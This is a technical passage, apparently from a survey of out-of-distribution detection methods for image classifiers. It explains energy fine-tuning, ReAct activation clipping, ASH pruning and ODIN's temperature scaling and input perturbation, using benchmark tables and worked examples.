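Liu and colleagues used the same outliers and training settings for both methods, including ten passes through the training data. Energy fine-tuning took about six minutes on one graphics processor. The detection results are averages over the six OOD datasets from the original energy test, and all values are percentages.

| Training set and method | FPR95 | AUROC | Test error |
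|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, energy score without fine-tuning | 33.01 | 91.88 | 5.16 |
| CIFAR-10, Outlier Exposure | 8.53 | 98.30 | 5.32 |
| CIFAR-10, energy fine-tuning | 3.32 | 98.92 | 4.87 |
| CIFAR-100, energy score without fine-tuning | 73.60 | 79.56 | 24.04 |
| CIFAR-100, Outlier Exposure | 58.10 | 85.19 | 24.30 |
| CIFAR-100, energy fine-tuning | 47.55 | 88.46 | 24.58 |

These were very strong results in 2020, and the fine-tuned networks lost little accuracy. Test error fell slightly on CIFAR-10 and rose by about half a point on CIFAR-100. (The paper's text gives the CIFAR-10 error as 4.98%, not 4.87%.) Each fine-tuned network comes from a single run, so differences this small may be noise.

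More than half of the CIFAR-100 advantage over Outlier Exposure comes from one dataset, SVHN, where FPR95 was 28.97%, compared with 65.91% for Outlier Exposure. On the other five datasets, the advantage averaged about five percentage points. The fine-tuned network still accepted 65% of the LSUN-Resize images and 67% of the iSUN images. A detector based on Mahalanobis distances between features accepted only 21% and 26% of them, without fine-tuning. Training on many outliers evidently did not make the network sensitive to every unusual feature of an image.

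### What the gain depends on

The outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a varied collection of small pictures from the web. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are subsets of this collection, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so the outliers closely matched the training images in size and style. Few other applications have such closely matched outliers available. Liu and colleagues removed the pictures that appear in CIFAR, but such a broad collection probably still contained many pictures resembling the test outliers.

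Similarity between the training and test outliers inflates the results. If both sets include bottles, the network only has to learn to recognise bottles, as in ordinary classification, and may be no better at rejecting things it has never seen. Zhang and colleagues say the first version of their own benchmark had this fault, which "silently turned OOD detection into a trivial supervised classification problem".

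The new version uses a set of outliers whose classes do not overlap with those of the test outliers. The set consists of the 800 ImageNet classes that are not in Tiny ImageNet, a smaller dataset used for testing, minus 203 related to CIFAR's classes. Outlier Exposure still worked well with the remaining 597. On near-OOD images, its AUROC was 94.82% for CIFAR-10 and 88.30% for CIFAR-100, compared with 87.58% and 80.91% for the energy score of an ordinary network.

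But training outliers can still resemble the test images after the classes are separated. Zhang and colleagues attribute the strong CIFAR-100 result to the similarity between the outliers and the Tiny ImageNet test images, and conclude that outlier data helps mainly when the two are similar. With a 200-class subset of ImageNet as the training set, Outlier Exposure reached only 89.02% on far-OOD images, below the plain energy score's 90.86%. Their main comparison does not include energy fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of that method's lead would remain under the stricter separation.

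Wu and colleagues avoid collecting outliers. They note that good outliers are scarce in fields such as medical and industrial imaging, and that collected outliers often include ID images that someone has to filter out. Their method instead transforms the training images, for example by rotating them or keeping only their edges, and trains the network to give the transformed versions higher energy than the originals. It also replaces the two squared penalties with a new loss. They report that the method matches or outperforms the best existing methods. However, a network trained this way may reject familiar objects seen from unusual angles, because rotating an image doesn't change what object it shows.

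### ReAct: clipping large activations

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it loses the main convenience of a post-hoc method. *ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) keeps the trained network and changes only its activations, the numbers its units produce for a given image. It changes the last set of activations before the logits, usually called the features, which are never negative in the networks studied.

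When a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, was given ImageNet pictures, the average activation was nearly the same for every unit in its feature layer. On pictures of plants from outside its classes, the average varied widely between units, and a few units had very high averages. Large activations can produce large logits, and so low energy, even when the image shows none of the classes.

ReAct has three steps:

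1. Run ID images through the network and find a limit c that 90% of their activations fall below.
2. For each test image, replace every feature larger than c with c.
3. Compute the logits from the clipped features, and the energy from those logits.

On the same ResNet-50, ReAct reduced the average FPR95 over four OOD datasets from 58.41% to 31.43%. The result depends heavily on the clipping limit. Setting it at the 99th percentile gave 44.57%, and the 65th gave 74.62%, which is worse than not clipping. Sun and colleagues chose the 90th percentile using images of random noise, so they did not need real outliers for tuning. Clipping lowered classification accuracy from 75.08% to 73.75%, but a system can avoid this loss by classifying the images it accepts with the unclipped features.

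Clipping also stops −E from growing without bound far from the training data, because no logit can exceed a fixed limit when every feature lies between 0 and c.

### Why the activations might be abnormal

Sun and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation is one plausible cause of abnormally large activations. This common network component subtracts a unit's average activation from each new value, divides by the standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. The average and standard deviation come from the training images, so they may be wrong for an image from elsewhere and can make the result too large.

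To test this, they recalculated the averages and standard deviations on a batch of outside images. The activations then looked like those of ID images, and AUROC on the plant pictures rose from 89.95% to 99.59%, compared with 96.22% for ReAct. This supports the explanation, but the recalculation used a batch known to contain only outside images, so the detector achieved the high AUROC with some advance information about which images were outside ones.

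Batch normalisation can't be the whole cause, though. Sun and colleagues found similarly irregular activations in networks with other forms of normalisation, and ReAct helped there too. It reduced FPR95 from 50.34% to 26.80% with weight normalisation, which rescales the weights and stores no such averages.

Sun and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why clipping should help. If OOD activations are more spread out and more skewed towards large values, clipping removes more from them on average than from ID activations. To extend this to the logits, they assume that each class's weights have a positive sum. Adding a large enough constant to every weight would make the sums positive, but it would also change the energy, because it adds a multiple of the image's total activation to every logit. Sun and colleagues treat the assumption as harmless because the class probabilities stay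 the same. Weight decay also pushes the average weight vector over the classes towards zero, and if it reaches zero, the sums can't all be positive. Sun and colleagues note that the condition isn't necessary, and their experiments don't impose it, so the evidence for ReAct is mainly experimental.

### ASH: removing most activations

ASH (activation shaping) alters activations more drastically. In *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022) start from the idea that large networks produce far more detailed features than classification needs, so simplifying them should do little harm to accuracy. They found that it also improved OOD detection. Their argument about redundancy doesn't explain why OOD images would have abnormal activations.

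For each image, ASH sets the smallest activations to zero, typically between 60% and 95% of them. The cut-off comes from the image itself, so ASH needs no statistics from the training set. It then treats the remaining activations in one of three ways:

- ASH-P leaves them as they are.
- ASH-B gives them all the same value, chosen so that the total activation is the same as before pruning.
- ASH-S multiplies them by exp(s1/s2), where s1 is the total activation before pruning and s2 is the total after it.

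To see how the treatments differ on the invented images, suppose that the dog logit is the sum of ten features. Image A has five features of 1.0 and five of 0.8, so its logit is 9. Image B has one feature of 4, four of 0.15 and five of 0.08, so its logit is 5. ReAct caps each feature at 1, and ASH removes the five smallest features.

| Treatment | Dog logit, image A | Dog logit, image B |
|---|---|---|
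| None | 9.0 | 5.0 |
| ReAct | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| ASH-P | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| ASH-S | 30.2 | 13.6 |

ReAct widens the gap by cutting image B's one large feature. Pruning alone nearly closes the gap, because image A loses many moderately large features and image B loses almost nothing. ASH-S scales up the remaining features according to that loss, multiplying image A's by 6.0 and image B's by only 3.0. Using the same multiplier for every image would not improve the ranking. Image A gets the larger multiplier because its activation is more evenly spread, so ASH-S should work well on networks where familiar images have more evenly spread activation than outsiders, and badly where the reverse is true.

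Djurisic and colleagues tested ASH on ImageNet with the same kind of network and OOD datasets as ReAct's tests. ASH-P reduced average FPR95 from 58.41% to 50.32%, while ASH-B and ASH-S reduced it to about 23%, so most of the gain came from what happens after pruning. Djurisic and colleagues also replaced the surviving activations with random numbers between 0 and 10. With 65% of activations removed, FPR95 was 45.37%, still better than with the plain energy score. Knowing which units respond most strongly must therefore be useful even without their exact values.

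Removing 90% of the activations lowered classification accuracy only from 76.13% to 74.98%. Djurisic and colleagues say ASH adds little computation, but Zhang and colleagues list it among methods that can make inference far slower.

### Gains that depend on the network

In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, the advantage of both methods over plain energy varied greatly with the training set. The values below are AUROC in percent. The network was a ResNet-50 for the full ImageNet and a smaller ResNet-18 for the other training sets.

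| Training set and OOD group | Energy score | ReAct | ASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near-OOD | 87.58 | 87.11 | 75.27 |
| CIFAR-10, far-OOD | 91.21 | 90.42 | 78.49 |
| CIFAR-100, far-OOD | 79.77 | 80.39 | 80.58 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes, near-OOD | 82.50 | 81.87 | 82.38 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes, far-OOD | 90.86 | 92.31 | 93.90 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes, near-OOD | 75.89 | 77.38 | 78.17 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes, far-OOD | 89.47 | 93.67 | 95.74 |

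On the full ImageNet, ASH reduced the share of wrongly ranked far-OOD pairs from 10.5% to 4.3%. On CIFAR-10, ASH made detection much worse, and ReAct made little difference.

The CIFAR-10 result is surprising because Djurisic and colleagues had reported that ASH-S raised average AUROC there from 94.57% to 96.61%. Both tests included SVHN, Textures and Places365, so the choice of OOD images is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference. But Djurisic and colleagues used a different network, DenseNet-101, and the version and settings of ASH may also have differed.

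How a network is trained affects how well detectors work on it, even when its architecture stays the same. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) ran 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but by different methods. ReAct and ASH did best, or nearly best, on the network trained by the original, plain method. Some newer methods, such as blending pairs of training images, improve accuracy but also compress the features and make more of them zero or nearly zero. Detectors that depend on particular activation patterns then tend to do worse.

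In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, for example, training with RegMixup, which blends images in this way, raised the near-OOD AUROC of MSP from 83.34% to 84.13% on the 200-class ImageNet subset but lowered that of ASH from 82.38% to 79.38%. By contrast, training with AugMix, which combines several distorted copies of the same image, raised ASH's near-OOD AUROC on the full ImageNet from 78.17% to 82.16%. ReAct and ASH did much worse on vision transformers, a newer type of network, than on the ResNet-50.

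Krumpl and colleagues studied only ImageNet, so their results don't directly explain ASH's failure on CIFAR-10, though a difference in activation patterns is a plausible cause there too. ASH still had one of the best average ranks across their 56 networks, so its dependence on training doesn't make it a poor choice in general. For networks with heavily modified training, they recommend either using detectors based on distances or other statistics of the features, or testing candidate detectors on the specific network.

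## ODIN's first step: softmax at a high temperature

ODIN keeps the softmax that the energy score drops, but computes it at a much higher temperature. Liang and colleagues combine this with a second step, a small change to the image. With the first step alone, the score is

S(x) = exp(f_max/T) / (exp(f_1/T) + exp(f_2/T) + ... + exp(f_K/T))

where f_max is the largest logit and T is the temperature, often 1,000. At T = 1 this is the maximum softmax probability (MSP). Dividing every logit by the same positive number doesn't change which is largest, so the predicted class stays the same.

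Raising T does change how images rank against each other. The two invented images score as follows:

| Temperature | Image A (ID) | Image B (OOD) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9526 | 0.9957 |
| 3 | 0.7267 | 0.7523 |
| 4 | 0.6645 | 0.6367 |
| 10 | 0.4705 | 0.3934 |
| 100 | 0.2728 | 0.2627 |
| 1,000 | 0.25225 | 0.25125 |

Above a temperature of about 3.4, the order switches and the dog scores higher than the outsider. At T = 1,000 both scores are close to 1/4, because dividing by T makes the four logits nearly equal, and equal logits give equal probabilities. The scores differ by only 0.001, but a cut-off of 0.252 still accepts the dog and rejects the outsider.

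At this scale, rounding to 16-bit numbers could give images with similar scores the same score, because neighbouring 16-bit numbers near 0.25 are 0.00024 apart. Standard 32-bit numbers are precise enough to avoid this.

### Why the order changes

The softmax score depends only on the gaps between the largest logit and the others. Writing g_i = f_max − f_i for the gap to class i, and dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(f_max/T), gives

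S(x) = 1 / (1 + the sum of exp(−g_i/T) over the other classes)

When T is much larger than the gaps, each exponential is approximately 1 − g_i/T + g_i²/(2T²). Liang and colleagues summarise the gaps with two averages over the K − 1 other classes:

U1 = average of g_i

U2 = average of g_i²

Substituting these into the score gives

S(x) ≈ 1 / (K − ((K − 1)/T) × (U1 − U2/(2T)))

K and T are the same for every image, so the ranking depends on U1 − U2/(2T). The score rises with the average gap, U1, and falls with the average squared gap, U2. Raising T shrinks the U2 term until U1 alone determines the order.

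Image A has gaps of 3, 16 and 17, so its U1 is 12 and its U2 is 184.67. Image B has gaps of 6, 7 and 7, so its U1 is 6.67 and its U2 is 44.67. At T = 1,000, U1 − U2/(2T) is 11.91 for image A and 6.64 for image B, which puts them in the right order by a wide margin.

The approximation works well at high temperatures but is unreliable at low ones. It predicts that the order switches at a temperature of about 13, but the order actually switches at 3.4. The prediction is wrong because gaps of 16 and 17 are not small compared with 13. The approximation therefore can't be used to find the lowest temperature that would work.

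### Why familiar images have a large U2

U2 equals the variance of the gaps plus the square of U1, so an image with a larger average gap tends to have a larger U2. To separate the effect of the variance from that of the average gap, Liang and colleagues compared images with similar U1. On a DenseNet image classifier, CIFAR-10 images still had a higher average U2 than out-of-distribution images because the CIFAR-10 gaps were more uneven.

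Liang and colleagues suggest that this happens because some training classes share features while others have little in common. In their example, a real dog picture had a cat logit close to its dog logit and much lower logits for the vehicle classes. A picture from Tiny ImageNet also had one large logit, but its other logits were all close together. The invented images have the same pattern, with the variance of the gaps at 40.67 for image A and only 0.22 for image B.

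Uneven gaps lower the ordinary softmax score because one close class receives far more probability than several distant ones. MSP ranks the dog in image A below the outsider in image B only because the dog looks like a cat. If all three of image A's gaps were 12, its MSP would be 0.99998 instead of 0.953. Making image B's gaps equal would barely change its score, from 0.9957 to 0.9962.

A theorem in *The Open-World Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for OOD Intent Classification* (2022), a paper on sorting user requests by purpose, supports this account without assuming a very large T. The theorem compares a familiar request and an unfamiliar one that have the same ordinary softmax score. If the familiar request's logits below the top one are more uneven, its score is at least as high as the unfamiliar request's at any temperature above 1. Raising the temperature gives more weight to classes whose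 logits are far below the top one, and the unfamiliar request has more classes at a middling distance to take probability from its top class.

*Dense open-set recognition with synthetic outliers generated by Real NVP* (2020) describes the same pattern in networks that classify every pixel. A pixel on the border between two objects usually has two high logits, one for each object, and much lower logits for the rest. Its MSP is low, so the detector wrongly flags it as an outlier. Raising the temperature lowers the MSP of these pixels less than that of pixels whose logits, other than the highest, are all alike, and the paper found that this improved detection.

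This explanation works less well for out-of-distribution images that resemble a known class. Liang and colleagues trained networks on 80 of CIFAR-100's classes and used the other 20 as out-of-distribution data. An image of an apple, a known class, and an image of a red pepper, an unknown class, produced very similar logits. For both images, the second and third largest logits were close to the largest. The gaps between the apple's logits therefore lacked the distinctive unevenness that a higher temperature corrects.

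### Why 1,000 is not a special number

Liang and colleagues tested networks trained on CIFAR-10, without changing the images, and found that detection improved as the temperature rose but levelled off above about 100. This fits the formula, because the U2 term is already small at that temperature. For image A, it is 0.92 at T = 100 and 0.09 at T = 1,000, compared with a U1 of 12.

The ODIN paper chose T from ten values between 1 and 1,000. The largest, 1,000, was best for every set of OOD photographs except the 20 held-back CIFAR-100 classes, for which T = 1 was best on all three networks. T = 1 was also best for random noise on some networks. However, the paper tuned the temperature together with the size of the change to the image, so these choices don't show which temperature would have been best by itself.

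In *Generalized ODIN*, Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020) rely on this levelling off to fix T at 1,000 in all their experiments instead of tuning it on out-of-distribution images.

Liang and colleagues also prove that the detection error approaches a constant as T grows. They rescale the score to T(K − 1/S), which keeps the images in the same order and approaches (K − 1) × U1. In the limit, the share of OOD images accepted at a given true positive rate therefore depends only on how U1 is distributed among ID and OOD images. The proof doesn't show that this limit is better than the result at T = 1, since that depends on the network and the images.

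U1 is the same quantity as the basic form of LogitGap, introduced earlier. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* includes a theorem that appears to favour LogitGap over high-temperature softmax. By this theorem, LogitGap's false positive rate is no higher than the softmax score's when T exceeds 2(K − 1). According to the paper, the advantage grows with T because high temperatures spread the probability too evenly across the classes.

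That conclusion conflicts with the limit, in which both scores rank images identically. The theorem also holds whatever the OOD images look like, so its inequality must hold for ID images too. At the theorem's cut-offs, LogitGap therefore accepts no more images of either kind than softmax does. This doesn't show that LogitGap detects OOD images better when both scores accept 95% of ID images.

The same paper gives a better reason to doubt that U1 is the ideal score. With many classes, most of the gaps in the average belong to classes unrelated to the image, and the lowest logits overlap heavily between ID and OOD images. The paper tested different numbers of classes on CLIP, a model that matches images to text, using 100 ImageNet classes. Averaging the gaps over only the top 20% to 50% of classes gave consistently strong results, while including many more made detection worse. Softmax at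 a moderate temperature also gives the lowest logits less weight, so it might do better than T = 1,000 on such models.

### Temperature for calibration

Temperature is also commonly used to make a classifier's confidence match its accuracy, which requires a much lower value than ODIN uses. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) uses it this way. When a calibrated classifier's top probability is 0.8, for example, it is right about 80% of the time. Modern networks tend to be overconfident, so their probabilities need to be made less extreme.

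Guo and colleagues choose the T that minimises the cross-entropy loss on held-out labelled images. They measure the remaining error by grouping predictions by confidence and averaging the difference between each group's confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. Using the chosen T reduced this error for a 110-layer ResNet from 16.53% to 1.26% on CIFAR-100 and from 4.6% to 0.83% on CIFAR-10.

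ODIN's temperature would leave a classifier badly calibrated. At T = 1,000, a classifier with ten classes gives its top class a probability of about 10% on almost every image, even if it is right 95% of the time. A temperature that calibrates a classifier may also be too low to fix the ranking. At T = 2, image A scores 0.817 and image B, the outsider, still scores higher, at 0.901. Calibration uses only images from the known classes, so it doesn't select for a temperature that separates them from outsiders.

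Hsu and colleagues let the network learn a separate divisor for each image. The logit for class i becomes h_i(x)/g(x), where the network computes both parts from its features and g lies between 0 and 1. They start from the fact that a softmax probability assumes the image belongs to one of the known classes. Suppose an image has a 10% chance of being in-distribution and a 9% chance of being an in-distribution dog. Given that it is in-distribution, the chance that it is a dog is 0.09/0.1, or 90%, which looks confident.

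They hope that h will behave like the 9% and g like the 10%, so they use either g or the largest h_i as the detection score. They acknowledge that the design encourages this split but doesn't guarantee it. The network has to learn g during training, so the method is no longer post-hoc.

### Why the energy score needs the opposite temperature

High temperatures helped softmax in the ODIN experiments but harmed the energy score in those of Liu and colleagues. The two results are consistent, because temperature affects the scores differently. At any temperature,

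T log S(x) = maximum logit + E(x)

where E is the energy at the same temperature. The softmax score therefore compares the maximum logit with −E.

At T = 1 the two nearly cancel, because −E is close to the maximum logit. At a high temperature, only the mean logit separates one image's −E from another's. The energy score has then lost the maximum logit, while the softmax score has stopped cancelling it out:

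| Score | What ranks the images at T = 1 | What ranks the images at high T |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Mostly the gaps to the closest rivals | Maximum logit minus mean logit |
| Energy (−E) | Roughly the maximum logit | Mean logit |

At T = 1,000, the two invented images have almost the same −E. Subtracting −E from the maximum logit gives 9 − 1,386.32 = −1,377.32 for image A and 5 − 1,386.30 = −1,381.30 for image B. The difference of nearly 4 comes almost entirely from the maximum logits.

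When weight decay keeps the mean logit nearly constant across images, high-temperature softmax ranks the images almost exactly as the maximum logit does. The energy score at T = 1 is also close to the maximum logit, so all three scores should give similar results, even though the softmax temperature is 1,000 times higher. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* also reports that ID and OOD images often have similar mean logits.

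That paper's results for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 fit only part of this prediction. The values are averages over six OOD datasets, in percent:

| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 37.17 | 89.83 |
| Maximum logit | 48.23 | 89.90 |
| Energy score | 48.25 | 90.00 |
| ODIN | 63.81 | 86.26 |

The maximum logit and the energy score perform almost identically, as expected, but ODIN performs much worse. ODIN's change to the image may be the reason, although the paper doesn't test the high temperature without that change. MSP has by far the lowest FPR95, so replacing it with a score that follows the maximum logit can make detection worse on some networks.

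### What ODIN cannot detect

Adding the same constant to all of an image's logits changes its energy score but not its ODIN score, whatever the temperature. So when such a shift has nothing to do with whether the image is familiar, it can't distort the ODIN score.

It also ignores shifts that do carry such information. Subtracting 4 from each of image A's logits would lower its −E from 9.05 to 5.05, but its ODIN score would stay the same. This matters most after energy fine-tuning, which can train a network to give outliers a lower mean logit than familiar images. ODIN's score would discard that difference, which is part of what the network learned.

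## ODIN's second step: a small change to the image

Before it computes the final score, ODIN changes every pixel value slightly, in the direction that makes the network more confident in its prediction. This raises the score of nearly every image, so it helps detection only if the scores of in-distribution (ID) images rise more than those of out-of-distribution (OOD) images.

### The procedure

The complete method of Liang and colleagues has five steps:

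1. Run the image x through the network and find the predicted class and its softmax score S(x) at temperature T.
2. Run the network backwards to get the gradient of log S(x) with respect to the pixels. This has one entry per pixel value, giving the rate at which log S changes as that value increases.
3. Add a small amount ε (epsilon) to each pixel value with a positive entry, and subtract ε from each one with a negative entry.
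4. Run the changed image through the network and compute its softmax score at the same temperature.
5. Accept the image if this score is above the cut-off.

The paper writes the third step as x − ε sign(−gradient). The two minus signs cancel, so the changed image is

x' = x + ε sign(gradient of log S(x))

The system can still classify the original image, so the change doesn't affect accuracy on the images it accepts.

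The change is too small to see. Liang and colleagues tried 21 values of ε from 0 to 0.004, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary image file are about 0.0039 apart on that scale, so even the largest ε changes a pixel by about one level.

This step adapts the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced to make adversarial examples, images altered so that a network misclassifies them. Their method moves each pixel value in the direction that lowers the true class's probability, so it requires the image's label. ODIN raises the probability of the predicted class instead, which it can do without a label. If the prediction is correct and the temperature is the same, the two methods move each pixel value in opposite directions.

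### How much the score rises

For a small step, the change in log S is approximately the sum, over all pixel values, of the gradient entry times the change in that value. Each change is ε with the same sign as the gradient entry, so every product is positive and equals ε times the size of the entry. Adding them up gives

log S(x') ≈ log S(x) + ε × (L1 norm of the gradient)

where the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. No other change of at most ε per pixel value would raise this approximation further. A CIFAR picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all, so many tiny effects can add up to a noticeable gain.

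Suppose that the gradient norm at T = 1,000 is 2 for image A, the dog, and 0.5 for image B, the outsider. With ε = 0.0012, the scores change as follows:

| | Image A (ID) | Image B (OOD) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| log S before the change | −1.3773 | −1.3813 | 0.0040 |
| Gain | 0.0024 | 0.0006 | 0.0018 |
| log S after the change | −1.3749 | −1.3807 | 0.0058 |

The gains are tiny because the high temperature compresses all the scores. Multiplying by T converts them to logits. At this temperature, the score depends almost entirely on how far the largest logit exceeds the mean logit. The change to the image raises this difference from 9 to about 11.4 for the dog and from 5 to about 5.6 for the outsider.

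High-temperature softmax already ranked these two images correctly, so the wider gap doesn't improve detection here. The step would help with an outsider that started with the same score as the dog. With a norm of 0.5, that outsider would end up 0.0018 below the dog. The step can also make detection worse. If the two norms were swapped, the gap between images A and B would shrink to 0.0022, and any ε above about 0.0027 would rank the outsider above the dog.

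### Do familiar images have larger gradients?

Liang and colleagues measured the gradient norms on a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. At T = 1,000, CIFAR-10 images tended to have larger norms than images from most of the OOD datasets.

That alone would not show that the step improves detection, because if the norm simply increased with the score, high-scoring images would gain the most and their ranking would stay the same. Liang and colleagues therefore also compared images with equal softmax scores, and the CIFAR-10 images still tended to have larger norms. The same pattern appeared at T = 1. They don't fully explain it, but note that it fits earlier findings that small changes to ID images can greatly alter softmax scores.

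The temperature affects the gradient too. Differentiating log S gives

gradient of log S = (1/T) × sum over the other classes of p_i × gradient of (f_max − f_i)

where p_i is the probability of class i at temperature T. At T = 1, a network that gives its top class a probability of 0.9999 leaves only 0.0001 for all the others, so the gradient almost vanishes and the step can barely raise the score. At T = 1,000 every class has nearly the same probability, so even a very confident prediction can have a substantial gradient once the factor 1/T is set aside. The factor 1/T is the same for all images and doesn't affect the comparison between them.

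The formula for the gain holds only for small steps. In a network of ReLU units, the gradient changes when a unit switches on or off, and a larger step switches more units. The gradient at the original image then predicts the gain poorly. Liang and colleagues found that detection became worse when ε was too large, and they suggest that this was probably because the approximation no longer held.

Kim, Tadesse and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermatology Using Input Perturbation and Subset Scanning*, looked for the settings that made the softmax score of a skin-disease classifier least useful. With ε = 0.2 and T = 2, the score's AUROC fell to 50%, the same as guessing. They wanted these settings for a different detector, which looks for unusual activations inside the network.

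### The original results

On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the FPR95 for cropped TinyImageNet images was 34.7% with maximum softmax probability (MSP) and 4.3% with ODIN, a large improvement for 2017. The table gives FPR95 in percent, with MSP first and ODIN second.

| OOD set | DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | WideResNet, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7 / 4.3 | 38.9 / 23.4 | 67.8 / 17.3 | 66.6 / 43.9 |
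| TinyImageNet, resized | 40.8 / 7.5 | 45.6 / 25.5 | 82.2 / 44.3 | 79.2 / 55.9 |
| LSUN, cropped | 39.3 / 8.7 | 35.0 / 21.8 | 69.4 / 17.6 | 74.0 / 39.6 |
| LSUN, resized | 33.6 / 3.8 | 35.0 / 17.6 | 83.3 / 44.0 | 82.2 / 56.5 |
| iSUN | 37.2 / 6.3 | 40.6 / 21.3 | 84.8 / 49.5 | 82.7 / 57.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 12.3 / 0.0 | 0.3 / 0.0 | 95.4 / 0.2 | 99.2 / 1.0 |

ODIN did better than MSP in every case, but it helped the WideResNet less, even though that network was the more accurate classifier on both training sets. The WideResNet's AUROC also improved less than its FPR95. When it was trained on CIFAR-10, its FPR95 on resized TinyImageNet fell by 20 points, while its AUROC rose only from 91.0% to 92.1%. This may be partly because Liang and colleagues chose T and ε to minimise FPR95.

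ODIN helped much less when the out-of-distribution images resembled the training images. In the test that treated 80 of CIFAR-100's classes as known and the other 20 as unknown, FPR95 fell only from 84.1% to 81.1% on the DenseNet, and by 2.1 and 4.0 points on two WideResNets. The best value of ε was 0.0002 or less on all three networks, and the best temperature was 1, so the tuned detector was almost the same as MSP.

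The results on whole datasets were mixed. A DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 wrongly accepted 57.1% of CIFAR-100 images with MSP and 47.2% with ODIN. With the two datasets swapped, the figures were 81.8% and 81.4%.

Liang and colleagues also found that the classifier was less accurate on the ID images ODIN rejected than on those ODIN accepted. When the cut-off accepted 80% of CIFAR-10 images, the DenseNet classified about 98.5% of the accepted images correctly but only about 82% of the rejected ones.

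### How much the perturbation adds

The original tests allow a rough separation of ODIN's two steps. For cropped LSUN, with the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the best ε was 0. The settings for this dataset therefore amount to high-temperature softmax without any change to the image. Liang and colleagues also tried them on the other datasets, which gives this comparison of FPR95 in percent:

| OOD set | MSP | High temperature only | High temperature and perturbation |
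|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7 | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 40.7 | 14.9 | 7.5 |
| LSUN, cropped | 39.3 | 8.1 | 13.8 |
| LSUN, resized | 33.6 | 10.4 | 4.8 |
| iSUN | 37.2 | 12.6 | 6.3 |
| Average | 37.1 | 10.5 | 7.3 |

The temperature accounts for about nine tenths of the average improvement. Adding the perturbation removed roughly half of the remaining errors on most datasets but increased them on cropped LSUN, presumably because those images don't have smaller gradients than CIFAR-10 images with similar scores. On the WideResNet, the averages are 39.0% for MSP, 27.3% with the high temperature only, and 23.5% with a perturbation tuned on cropped TinyImageNet.

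Indirect evidence from newer benchmarks is less favourable to the perturbation. It may be why ODIN did much worse than the maximum logit in the CIFAR-10 results given earlier. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reproduces average results from the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. In these results, ODIN's AUROC was also 0.6 to 0.8 points below the maximum logit's on CIFAR-100 and the two ImageNet training sets. Differences in the mean logit between images could also lower ODIN's results, so a test of ODIN with and without the perturbation on those networks would be more conclusive.

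The perturbation also requires two extra passes through the network, which bring ODIN's computation to at least about three times that of the energy score. Without the perturbation, ODIN would need no more computation than MSP. The backward pass also requires keeping the activations of the inner layers in memory, and software built only to run trained networks often doesn't support backward passes.

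### Tuning on the outsiders

The way Liang and colleagues chose T and ε is the most questionable part of the original experiments. For each OOD dataset, they set aside 1,000 images, chose the settings with the lowest FPR95 on those images, and tested ODIN on the rest. They never tuned and tested on the same image, but they still fitted the settings to each type of OOD image before testing. A deployed detector has to use the same settings for every input, and its designer may not have examples of the OOD images it will receive.

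Liang and colleagues answered this concern by tuning on one dataset and testing on the others, using networks trained on CIFAR-10. On the DenseNet, the choice of tuning dataset made little difference unless it was cropped LSUN. Even with that choice, ODIN accepted only 14.9% of resized TinyImageNet pictures, while MSP accepted 40.7%. Tuning on random noise worked exactly as well on the photographs as tuning on resized TinyImageNet, which is good evidence that the DenseNet results don't depend on tuning on the right kind of photographs.

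The defence is weaker for the WideResNet. On cropped LSUN, ODIN's FPR95 was 21.8% when Liang and colleagues tuned it on that dataset but 31.3% when they tuned it on resized TinyImageNet. MSP's FPR95 was 35.0%, so tuning on the other dataset removed most of ODIN's improvement over MSP.

They did not repeat the test for CIFAR-100, where the best settings varied more. On the DenseNet, the best ε ranged from 0.0018 to 0.0038, and the best temperature was 1,000 for photographs but 1 for noise.

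Kim and colleagues tuned ODIN on images of two skin diseases that they had left out of training, then tested it on skin photographs from a different collection, taken mostly with ordinary cameras and phones. The best settings on the two diseases were T = 10 and ε = 0, so the perturbation was switched off. With these settings, ODIN's AUROC on the new photographs was 74.5%, almost the same as the 74.4% for MSP.

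### Generalized ODIN

Hsu and colleagues removed the need for OOD images when choosing ε. They tried six values from 0.0025 to 0.08 on ID validation images and kept the one that gave the changed images the highest total score. They argue that ID scores generally rise more than OOD scores, so a step that raises ID scores a lot should also separate the two groups. But this criterion doesn't measure the separation, so it could select an ε that raises OOD scores as much as ID scores.

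Their second change is the decomposed confidence introduced earlier, with logits of the form h_i(x)/g(x). The divisor g comes from a weighted sum of the features, which a sigmoid function squeezes to between 0 and 1. Hsu and colleagues tried three ways to compute h_i:

- a weighted sum of the features, as in an ordinary classifier;
- minus the squared distance between the features and a learned centre for the class;
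- the cosine of the angle between the features and the class's weights.

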